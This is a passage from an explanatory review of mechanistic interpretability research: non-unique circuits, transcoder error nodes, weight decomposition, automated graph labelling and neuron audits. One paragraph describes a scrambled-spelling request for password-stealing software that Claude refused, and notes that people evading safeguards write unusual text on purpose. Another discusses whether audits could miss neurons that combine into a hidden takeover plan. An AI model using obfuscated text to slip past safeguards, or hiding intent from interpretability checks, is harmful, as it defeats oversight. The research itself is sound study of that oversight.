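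The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied adjust to the starting year, but this feature hardly does. It promotes 62 as the last two digits of the end year even for a war that began in 1790. Other features work only for a narrow range of years, and Goodfire says they look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. The feature for odd and even years is also active on phrases such as "pros and cons", apparently because it represents opposites in general, and it has no clear counterpart in the earlier account.

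The transcoder may therefore have replaced a general comparison with a collection of special cases, the kind of error that Olah's toy model illustrates. The experiment doesn't establish this, because many narrow features could also describe in fine detail what the neurons do together. Goodfire chose the features from a single sentence, and choosing them from many might have given a cleaner result. The measure of what each feature promotes was also designed for neurons, which write to the residual stream once, and may not suit features that write to several layers.

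The test was also easier than recovering a whole circuit, because it covered only how features at the last position affect the output, not how information about the starting year reaches them. It therefore gives reasonable evidence that circuit tracing can find relevant features, but little about whether it connects them correctly.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without a transcoder, researchers may be unable to settle on one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Such a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for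 "A without B" and "B without A".

The researchers ran parts of the network with everything else removed and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each circuit by trying to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

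One neuron can fit two labels. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0 if both are off, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are on. It computes OR if we count any activation of 1 or more as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". The activations don't determine which threshold to use.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They judged each match by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often patching the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate value changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly. They found 159 perfect matches in total, counting each possible placement of an algorithm's steps in the network separately.

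As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 working circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for models that perform many tasks. A network that computes only XOR has spare capacity, and when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The 85 circuits also only had to give the right answer on their own, whereas Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit in GPT-2 for completeness and minimality. Stricter tests would presumably rule out many of the 85.

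In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The search for XOR algorithms required each step to match particular neurons in a simple way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed such restrictions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

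The mapping between a network and an algorithm can work like a lookup table. If the activations at some layer are different for every input, the table can list, for each set of activations, the values that the algorithm's variables would have on that input. To test the match, a researcher changes one of those values and uses the table in reverse to find new activations to put into the network. Since nothing restricts the table, it can supply activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The test then succeeds every time because of the mapping, whether or not the network itself uses the algorithm.

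Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible mapping can make a model appear to implement an algorithm it doesn't use. With such mappings, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the indirect-object task, using language models with random weights that can't do the task. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that powerful probes have the same weakness.

Researchers usually require the mapping to be linear so that it can't memorise a separate entry for every input. Distributed alignment search, for example, only rotates the activation space before it swaps values. But this restriction assumes that the model stores its intermediate values along straight directions. Some information doesn't fit that assumption, such as the count of characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve. If researchers allow more complex mappings for such cases, they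 have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear mappings can also mislead, as the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 may show.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also used the indirect-object task to look for competing circuits. They treated GPT-2 as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. They used an optimiser to find connections that would keep the model preferring "Mary" to "John" when every other connection was set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections it had already chosen.

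This produced two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

The researchers repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. On eight other sets of test sentences and code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was right at least 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such alternatives should be common in large models. A decision between two names depends on a sum of many small contributions, so different subsets of them can add up to nearly the same result.

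The 11 shared connections could still be the core of the mechanism. On their own, they were enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them were enough 86.7% of the time. Those three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and an attention head in layer 10 to the output.

That path suggests how a circuit can work without being the model's own mechanism. The MLP layer supplies only the information that the head copies. Nothing supplies the queries and keys that determine where the head attends, so it must attend equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had classified this head (layer 10, head 7) as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so equal attention should lower the score of "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead.

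If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task by penalising the repeated name. In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the right answer *less* likely. The optimiser would then have found a use for the head that it doesn't have in GPT-2.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads that take over only after damage. One piece of evidence is that removing either of the two large circuits reduces the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

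But removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. If the second were a separate working mechanism, the model should still be able to use most of it. The model's failure suggests that both circuits rely on some of the 96 connections they share. The three-connection path may be among these. Removing any one of its connections from the full model hardly changes accuracy, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%.

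A large drop in accuracy after deleting part of a model doesn't show what that part normally does. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches that seems essential to song when researchers silence it suddenly, but the birds soon recover after permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region itself contributes.

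The experiments are stronger evidence that circuit-finding methods don't identify a unique circuit. ACDC, a standard method, goes through a model's connections one at a time and deletes those that make little difference to the output. Chen and colleagues found that changing the order in which ACDC considered the attention heads in each layer produced substantially different circuits. Another method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, chose different connections when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences.

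### Different connections, same computation?

Two circuits could have different connections and still carry out the same steps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the researchers used ACDC to find circuits for words in each of four frequency ranges and for a mixture of them. They ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits in total.

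Searches found different circuits for words of different frequencies, especially in larger models, but most of this variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies overlapped by only 36.6% on average, but circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency overlapped by just 38.5%. The differences therefore don't show that the model processes rare and common words with different mechanisms.

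The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one condition, such as rare words. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. This shared group includes the induction heads that continue repeated sequences.

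A test like this might miss real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with known differences. They trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models that learned both rules and used separate components for them, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing.

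The paper also identifies a flaw in how researchers often test circuits. If a circuit includes one connection from an attention head, many studies leave all of that head's other connections intact. In these models, doing so raised the measured accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions to 22 to 85 percentage points above what its own connections achieve.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore answers the worry that a model must have two mechanisms if two searches return different connections. It need not, and researchers can repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. The paper doesn't answer the other worries raised by Méloux and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. In fact, Bayat Makou and colleagues present their work as evidence that the non-uniqueness found in toy networks extends to real language models.

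Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit could have hundreds of incompatible interpretations. Showing that several circuits perform equally well doesn't reduce that number. Similarly, the clock and pizza networks both add correctly, although on most accounts they take different intermediate steps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did more than measure performance. They swapped activations between runs with common and rare words, and the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But in several models the swap worked best at or near the last layer, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. This shows that the model represents the answer the same way for both kinds of word, but reveals little about how the model computed it.

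The circuits in each pair from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* overlap far less than any in the copying study, because the researchers deliberately minimised the overlap. Nobody has applied the tests from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to those pairs. The copying study directly supports the view that many sets of connections can reproduce a behaviour, but the paper says it doesn't establish whether the model itself contains several independent pathways.

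The studies may disagree partly because they differ in how much of the model's behaviour a circuit must reproduce. ACDC compares a circuit's output with the model's scores for every possible next token. The main method in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* only requires the circuit to choose correctly between two names. When Chen and colleagues used another method and required circuits to match all of the model's scores, the smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had more tasks. Both results suggest that researchers can narrow the range of candidate circuits by requiring a circuit to explain more behaviour.

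All three papers study whole components or neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem. One attention head can do several jobs, so using learned features instead might resolve some of the ambiguity. But researchers would first have to choose a dictionary, and different dictionaries contain different features.

Joshi and colleagues suggest reporting the whole set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish, which they call an equivalence class. To tell apart two circuits that have given the same output on every test so far, researchers need an intervention under which the two circuits' outputs would differ.

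### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers hope to avoid unfaithful replacements by splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, for example, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For each input, their method estimates which pieces matter and scales down the rest by random amounts. Training adjusts the pieces so that the output stays the same and as few as possible matter for each input.

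The pieces have to add up to the original weights, which leaves less room to invent a computation that the model doesn't perform. A memorised feature like the one in Olah's toy model would have to come from weights that the layer has. But there may be several good ways to split the same weights.

The main obstacle has been the computing power the method requires. An earlier version needed too much of it, and was too sensitive to its settings, to be practical. The 2025 version needed less, but Bushnaq and colleagues still tested it on toy models, where they could compare the pieces with a known answer. Later that year, Christensen and Riggs extended it to GPT-2 Small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball, but these are far from a full account of the model.

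### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that wasn't needed for a particular task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

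One task was to close quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. There are so few connections that researchers can read this algorithm almost directly from the weights.

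These sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is far smaller than commercial models. A circuit found in a specially trained model also explains only that model, not Claude or GPT. The researchers report early attempts to link sparse models to existing ones, but the link is itself a learned replacement, so they would have to show that it is faithful to the existing model.

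### Shared tests for circuit discovery

Benchmarks let researchers compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. Some use Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the intended circuit in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, also covers ordinary language models as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It scores circuits on how well they reproduce the model's behaviour with few connections.

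A method that scores well on a benchmark may not work elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the circuit-finding method EAP-IG has the best average result on that benchmark. But in their copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

Chen and colleagues object more fundamentally that these benchmarks assume there is one right answer. A benchmark with a known circuit penalises a method that finds a different one, even if that circuit works just as well. Rewarding the smallest circuit may also favour one that works differently from the model. The path through GPT-2's negative name mover head, for example, has only three connections and gets most of the answers right, but it probably uses the head in a way that the model doesn't.

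## How much of a commercial model's reasoning can be traced

Even if all published circuits are accurate, together they describe only a small part of what commercial models do, and nobody can express that part as a single percentage. Researchers can measure how long a prompt a method can handle, how often they learn something from the resulting graph, how much of the computation the graph leaves out, and how many hours they need to understand it. A method can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

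Most of the figures for Claude date from March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues published their tracing method and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarised the results for a general audience. The later figures come from open models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automated the labelling of graphs, and Shilov and colleagues measured how often small groups of neurons account for part of a prediction.

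| Measure | Figure | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traced prompt | Tens of words | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 |
| Prompts whose graphs gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 |
| Replacement model predicts the same next token | 50% of a selected sample | Anthropic's 18-layer research model, March 2025 |
| Transcoder's reconstruction error | 11.5% | Anthropic's 18-layer research model, March 2025 |
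| Transcoder's reconstruction error | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 |
| Influence on the output that leads back to the prompt without meeting an error node | 61% in one example | Graph from a 10-million-feature transcoder, March 2025 |
| Time for a person to annotate one graph | One to two hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 |
| Cost for a language model to annotate one graph | $0.05 to $0.60 | Gemma-2-2B, 2026 |
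| Prompts on which a small group of neurons explains at least one layer's contribution | 10.3% | Llama-3.1-8B, November 2026 |

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is the closest thing to an overall success rate, but they chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so it isn't an estimate for the questions that users send. A satisfying graph is also incomplete. According to Anthropic, the method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

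Experiments on newer models, such as those on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5, examined a few chosen representations and didn't produce comparable figures for coverage.

### What the graphs leave out

The 50% match between the replacement model and the original also comes from a selected sample. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, and the original model's mistakes, which researchers often most want to explain.

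The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, but its reconstruction error was nearly twice as large. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct goes into the graph's error nodes, and a researcher tracing a path back from the answer has to stop there.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or the words of the prompt rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, the completeness score was 80% and the replacement score was 61%.

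The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a researcher can trace 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence through two steps, 51% through three, and 11% through ten. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder, completeness on the same prompt hardly changed (78%), but the replacement score fell to 37%. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, so influence can be lost at more steps. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders.

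Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which removes more of the computation. In another example, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 70%. Keeping 236 nodes would have raised the score to 87%. Researchers simplify the graph further for publication, often omitting parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the published diagrams explain.

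Error nodes may also be most common where tracing would be most useful. A user asked Claude for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to know how the model had recognised the request as harmful, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back any further. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

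By default, the graphs also show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. For example, when Claude invents a fact about a famous person, the "can't answer" features matter because they are *not* active. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about known and unknown people. A researcher who doesn't know what to compare has tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

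The connections that do appear in a graph predict the original model's behavior fairly well, at least in nearby layers. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The rankings of pairs by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew substantially in later layers. Researchers can therefore be more confident in short paths than in long ones.

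### From tens of words to thousands

Commercial models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Some of the work of tracing this reasoning stays the same however long the text is. Researchers train a transcoder once and can use it on any number of prompts, and they can reuse the description of a feature wherever that feature appears. The rest of the work grows with the text, some of it faster than the text itself.

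The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens. At an average of 235 per token, a 50-token prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 12,000 active features, while a 5,000-token reasoning trace would have about 1.2 million. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the length, because a feature can affect later-layer features at its own token position and every later one. A text 100 times as long therefore has about 10,000 times as many. Pruning would remove most of these connections, but a researcher still has to calculate which ones to keep.

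Each graph also explains only one output token, so a full account of a 5,000-token trace would need 5,000 graphs. Annotating them at one to two hours each would take one person roughly two and a half to five years of full-time work. Many of the tokens are routine and not worth tracing, but a researcher who traces only the important ones needs a way to find them.

Important tokens can also depend on one another. Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and answers "Austin" a paragraph later. A graph for "Austin" might lead back to the written word "Texas" and stop there, because it treats all the earlier text as given. The researcher needs a second graph to find out why the model wrote "Texas", and might need dozens for a long argument. If each graph independently had a one-in-four chance of giving satisfying insight, all four graphs in a chain would do so only once in 256 attempts. The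 chances are probably not independent, but a long chain will still fail more often than a single graph.

Written reasoning makes some of this tracing unnecessary, because a researcher can read the steps. She needs a graph only where the model may have reached a step differently from how its text suggests, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's hint to get a value for a cosine. The text alone may not show her which steps those are.

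Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that tracing reasoning of this length would require better methods and better ways to interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still wrote that models were developing reasoning "that we cannot yet trace".

Researchers can reduce the work of analyzing long texts by examining whole messages instead of individual tokens. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe a sparse autoencoder that works on whole turns of a conversation. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one message and train the autoencoder to reconstruct that average. If about 100 features are active at a time, a researcher has about 100 feature activations to examine in a 1,000-token message, compared with about 100,000 from an ordinary autoencoder.

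One test compared turn-averaged features with those from an ordinary autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. The test message gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. The strongest features from the ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what a researcher checking the conversation would want to know.

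In 77% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the turn-averaged features described a message more completely than ordinary features did. The turn-averaged features were worse for picking out a particular message from ten, scoring 74% against 95% for ordinary features, because ordinary features often respond to specific words in the message. The turn-averaged features kept their quality on messages 150 times as long as the average training message.

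The averaging also loses the order of events. A turn-averaged feature for wrong answers might show that the message contains information about an error somewhere, but not where the error arose or whether it affected what the model wrote next. The method makes representations easier to find in long texts, and researchers can then decide which passages to trace. Anthropic's interpretability researchers already work in roughly this order. They usually start with conversations where a model behaved worryingly, look for important features there, and may then use those features to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of features.

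### Language models that label graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had to group features into supernodes by hand. A year later, Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini to do this.

The study used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each feature in the pruned graph, based on five passages that strongly activate it and the words it promotes and suppresses. It then used these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to a group or leaving it out. Finally, it merged groups that meant the same thing and dropped irrelevant ones. This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585.

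Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to identify which five of ten passages activate a feature in the group.

| Who made the groups | Finding the feature | Finding the passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
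| GPT-5 mini, using the top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did as well as the human ones or better, but the test for features probably favours them. GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group belong together. People may group features with different descriptions because those features have the same effect on later ones. The test also took its wrong options from features that the annotator had left ungrouped. People grouped fewer features than GPT-5 mini did, so they may have left out more relevant ones, which would have made the wrong options harder to rule out.

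A more useful test is whether the pipeline finds a step that researchers know to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained the features but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong.

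They then tried the pipeline on text where they didn't know what to expect. They traced Gemma's prediction of the next word for 1,000 short extracts from Wikipedia, had GPT-5 mini annotate the graphs, and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. At $0.05 per graph, the annotation would cost about $50, while a researcher would need at least 1,000 hours to do it. They read the ten graphs that passed this filter and found two interesting.

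One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the extract never mentions water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. The river features might also be active because highways often follow rivers. To tell the difference, researchers could inhibit those features and see whether Gemma names something other than a river.

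People read only ten of the 1,000 graphs, so finding two interesting ones does not give a success rate for the full set. It does suggest that when labels are easy to produce, the work shifts to deciding which graphs are worth studying and testing what they seem to show.

The labels are also a weak point. On arithmetic, the pipeline's groups were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. People make similar mistakes when they rely on text examples. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature in Claude as representing sums that end in 5, because of the numbers that tended to follow it. They learned that it detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9 only because they could check its activity on every two-digit sum, and nobody can run a similar check on every possible harmful request.

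The pipeline also does not use information about where a feature is active and what it connects to, which distinguishes a circuit from a list of features. Two other methods use more of this information. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues describe each group of features by the input words that contributed to its activity and the outputs it contributed to, instead of the text that activates it most. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo have a language model write variations on the original prompt, then group features by how they respond to those variations. They test the groups by swapping features between prompts and comparing the effect with that of swapping random features from the same layers.

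### Are most neurons readable?

Researchers have recently reported much faster progress on describing a network's parts. In the audit in Cammarata's essay, about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of neurons' activity) in Qwen3-32B had one main job. In 2023, he and colleagues at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. He has since returned to that model and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have a single main meaning.

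Part of the change comes from looking for a different kind of explanation. Cammarata now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

Cammarata thinks some neurons acquire extra meanings by extending an old one, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, Cammarata describes another neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

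Mowshowitz points out that the earlier figure of 1.7% of a language model's neurons understood and the later figure of 90% aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata himself says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The 90% also counts poles, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative can count as two successes.

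Comparing the two figures for GPT-2 XL avoids these problems, but the figures measure different things. In 2023, the researchers scored automatic descriptions by how well they predicted each neuron's activity, while the 70% comes from judgments about whether a neuron has one main meaning. Someone could correctly judge that a neuron mostly detects V shapes and still be poor at predicting how strongly it will respond to a particular photograph. Sample size matters less, since chance would usually move a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points. Researchers would need to apply the 2023 test to the new descriptions to tell how much of the difference comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard.

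IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still have more than one meaning. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His more basic objection is that neurons that look harmless on their own might do something else in combination, even if every label is right. In the Hindustan Times example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. A thousand active neurons form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so nobody can rule this out by checking combinations one at a time.

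Cammarata replies to worries about scale by arguing that explanations constrain each other, as answers do in a crossword. If a researcher thinks a neuron detects dogs, but then learns that its strongest inputs come from neurons for wheels and windows, she has good reason to doubt her label. Each neuron she explains makes its neighbours easier to explain, so he argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety.

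This also partly answers Nanda. If a combination of neurons affects what the model does, something later in the network must respond to it. If another neuron does, an audit of every neuron should find one whose role is hard to explain without the combination. But the response could also be spread across many weak connections or come from an attention head. The audit also leaves 2% to 4% of poles unexplained, and in a model with millions of neurons, that is tens of thousands of poles that might respond to such combinations.

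The crossword argument depends on connections as well as labels, because a neighbouring neuron helps only if the researcher knows how strongly it contributes and when. There may be a great many connections, and Arora and colleagues needed 100,000 for a circuit of about 200 neurons. Researchers could test the argument by hiding some neurons' labels and predicting them from their neighbours' labels. If Cammarata is right, the predictions should improve as more neurons are labelled.

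He has promised a technical paper on the audit. Shilov and colleagues, who also work mainly at Goodfire, cite a 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The study's short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons will be strongly active. Predicting strong activity is a more demanding test than judging whether a neuron has one main function, but it doesn't cover weaker activity.

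### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

The researchers ran the model on 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated which five neurons in each layer mattered most to the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected by chance, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into tightly linked groups, which they call communities. To check the estimates, they looked for 28 neurons that others had already found to perform addition in this model. Depending on the task, their top 40 neurons included 61% to 93% of the known ones.

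One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", Llama normally predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial".

To measure such effects, Shilov and colleagues use KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", they got these median results:

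| Change to the six layers | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove nearly all the MLP neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and four that are almost always important | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers can do nearly all of the layers' work on this kind of prompt. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing any one of the six important neurons also did little harm, because the others could still produce the right result. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time might therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

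The method found thousands of communities. Some close brackets, determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", or copy a file name from earlier in the text. One with 42 neurons handles multiplication, and the model also uses it to convert kilometres into miles.

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. They counted a community as explaining a set of layers if removing it changed the prediction a lot (a KL divergence of at least 0.7) and removing the layers' other neurons instead changed it only a little (at most 0.2). Removing all of those layers' neurons also had to make a large difference, since otherwise almost any group would pass.

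On 10.3% of prompts, some community explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. The figure was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. On most of those prompts, the researchers have explained only the MLP neurons in a minority of the layers, at one position, with attention left as it was, so 10.3% is not the share of the model's behavior they have explained. Many of the communities have fewer than ten neurons and deal with particular words or stock phrases, so these results also reveal little about how a model works through a difficult problem.

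The remaining prompts may involve computations that need many neurons at once, or the search may have missed the groups responsible. Shilov and colleagues think both explanations probably apply. The search linked two neurons only if they appeared together on at least five prompts. It could therefore miss the kind of combination that worries Nanda, which might occur only in rare situations and never in an encyclopedia or a maths lesson.
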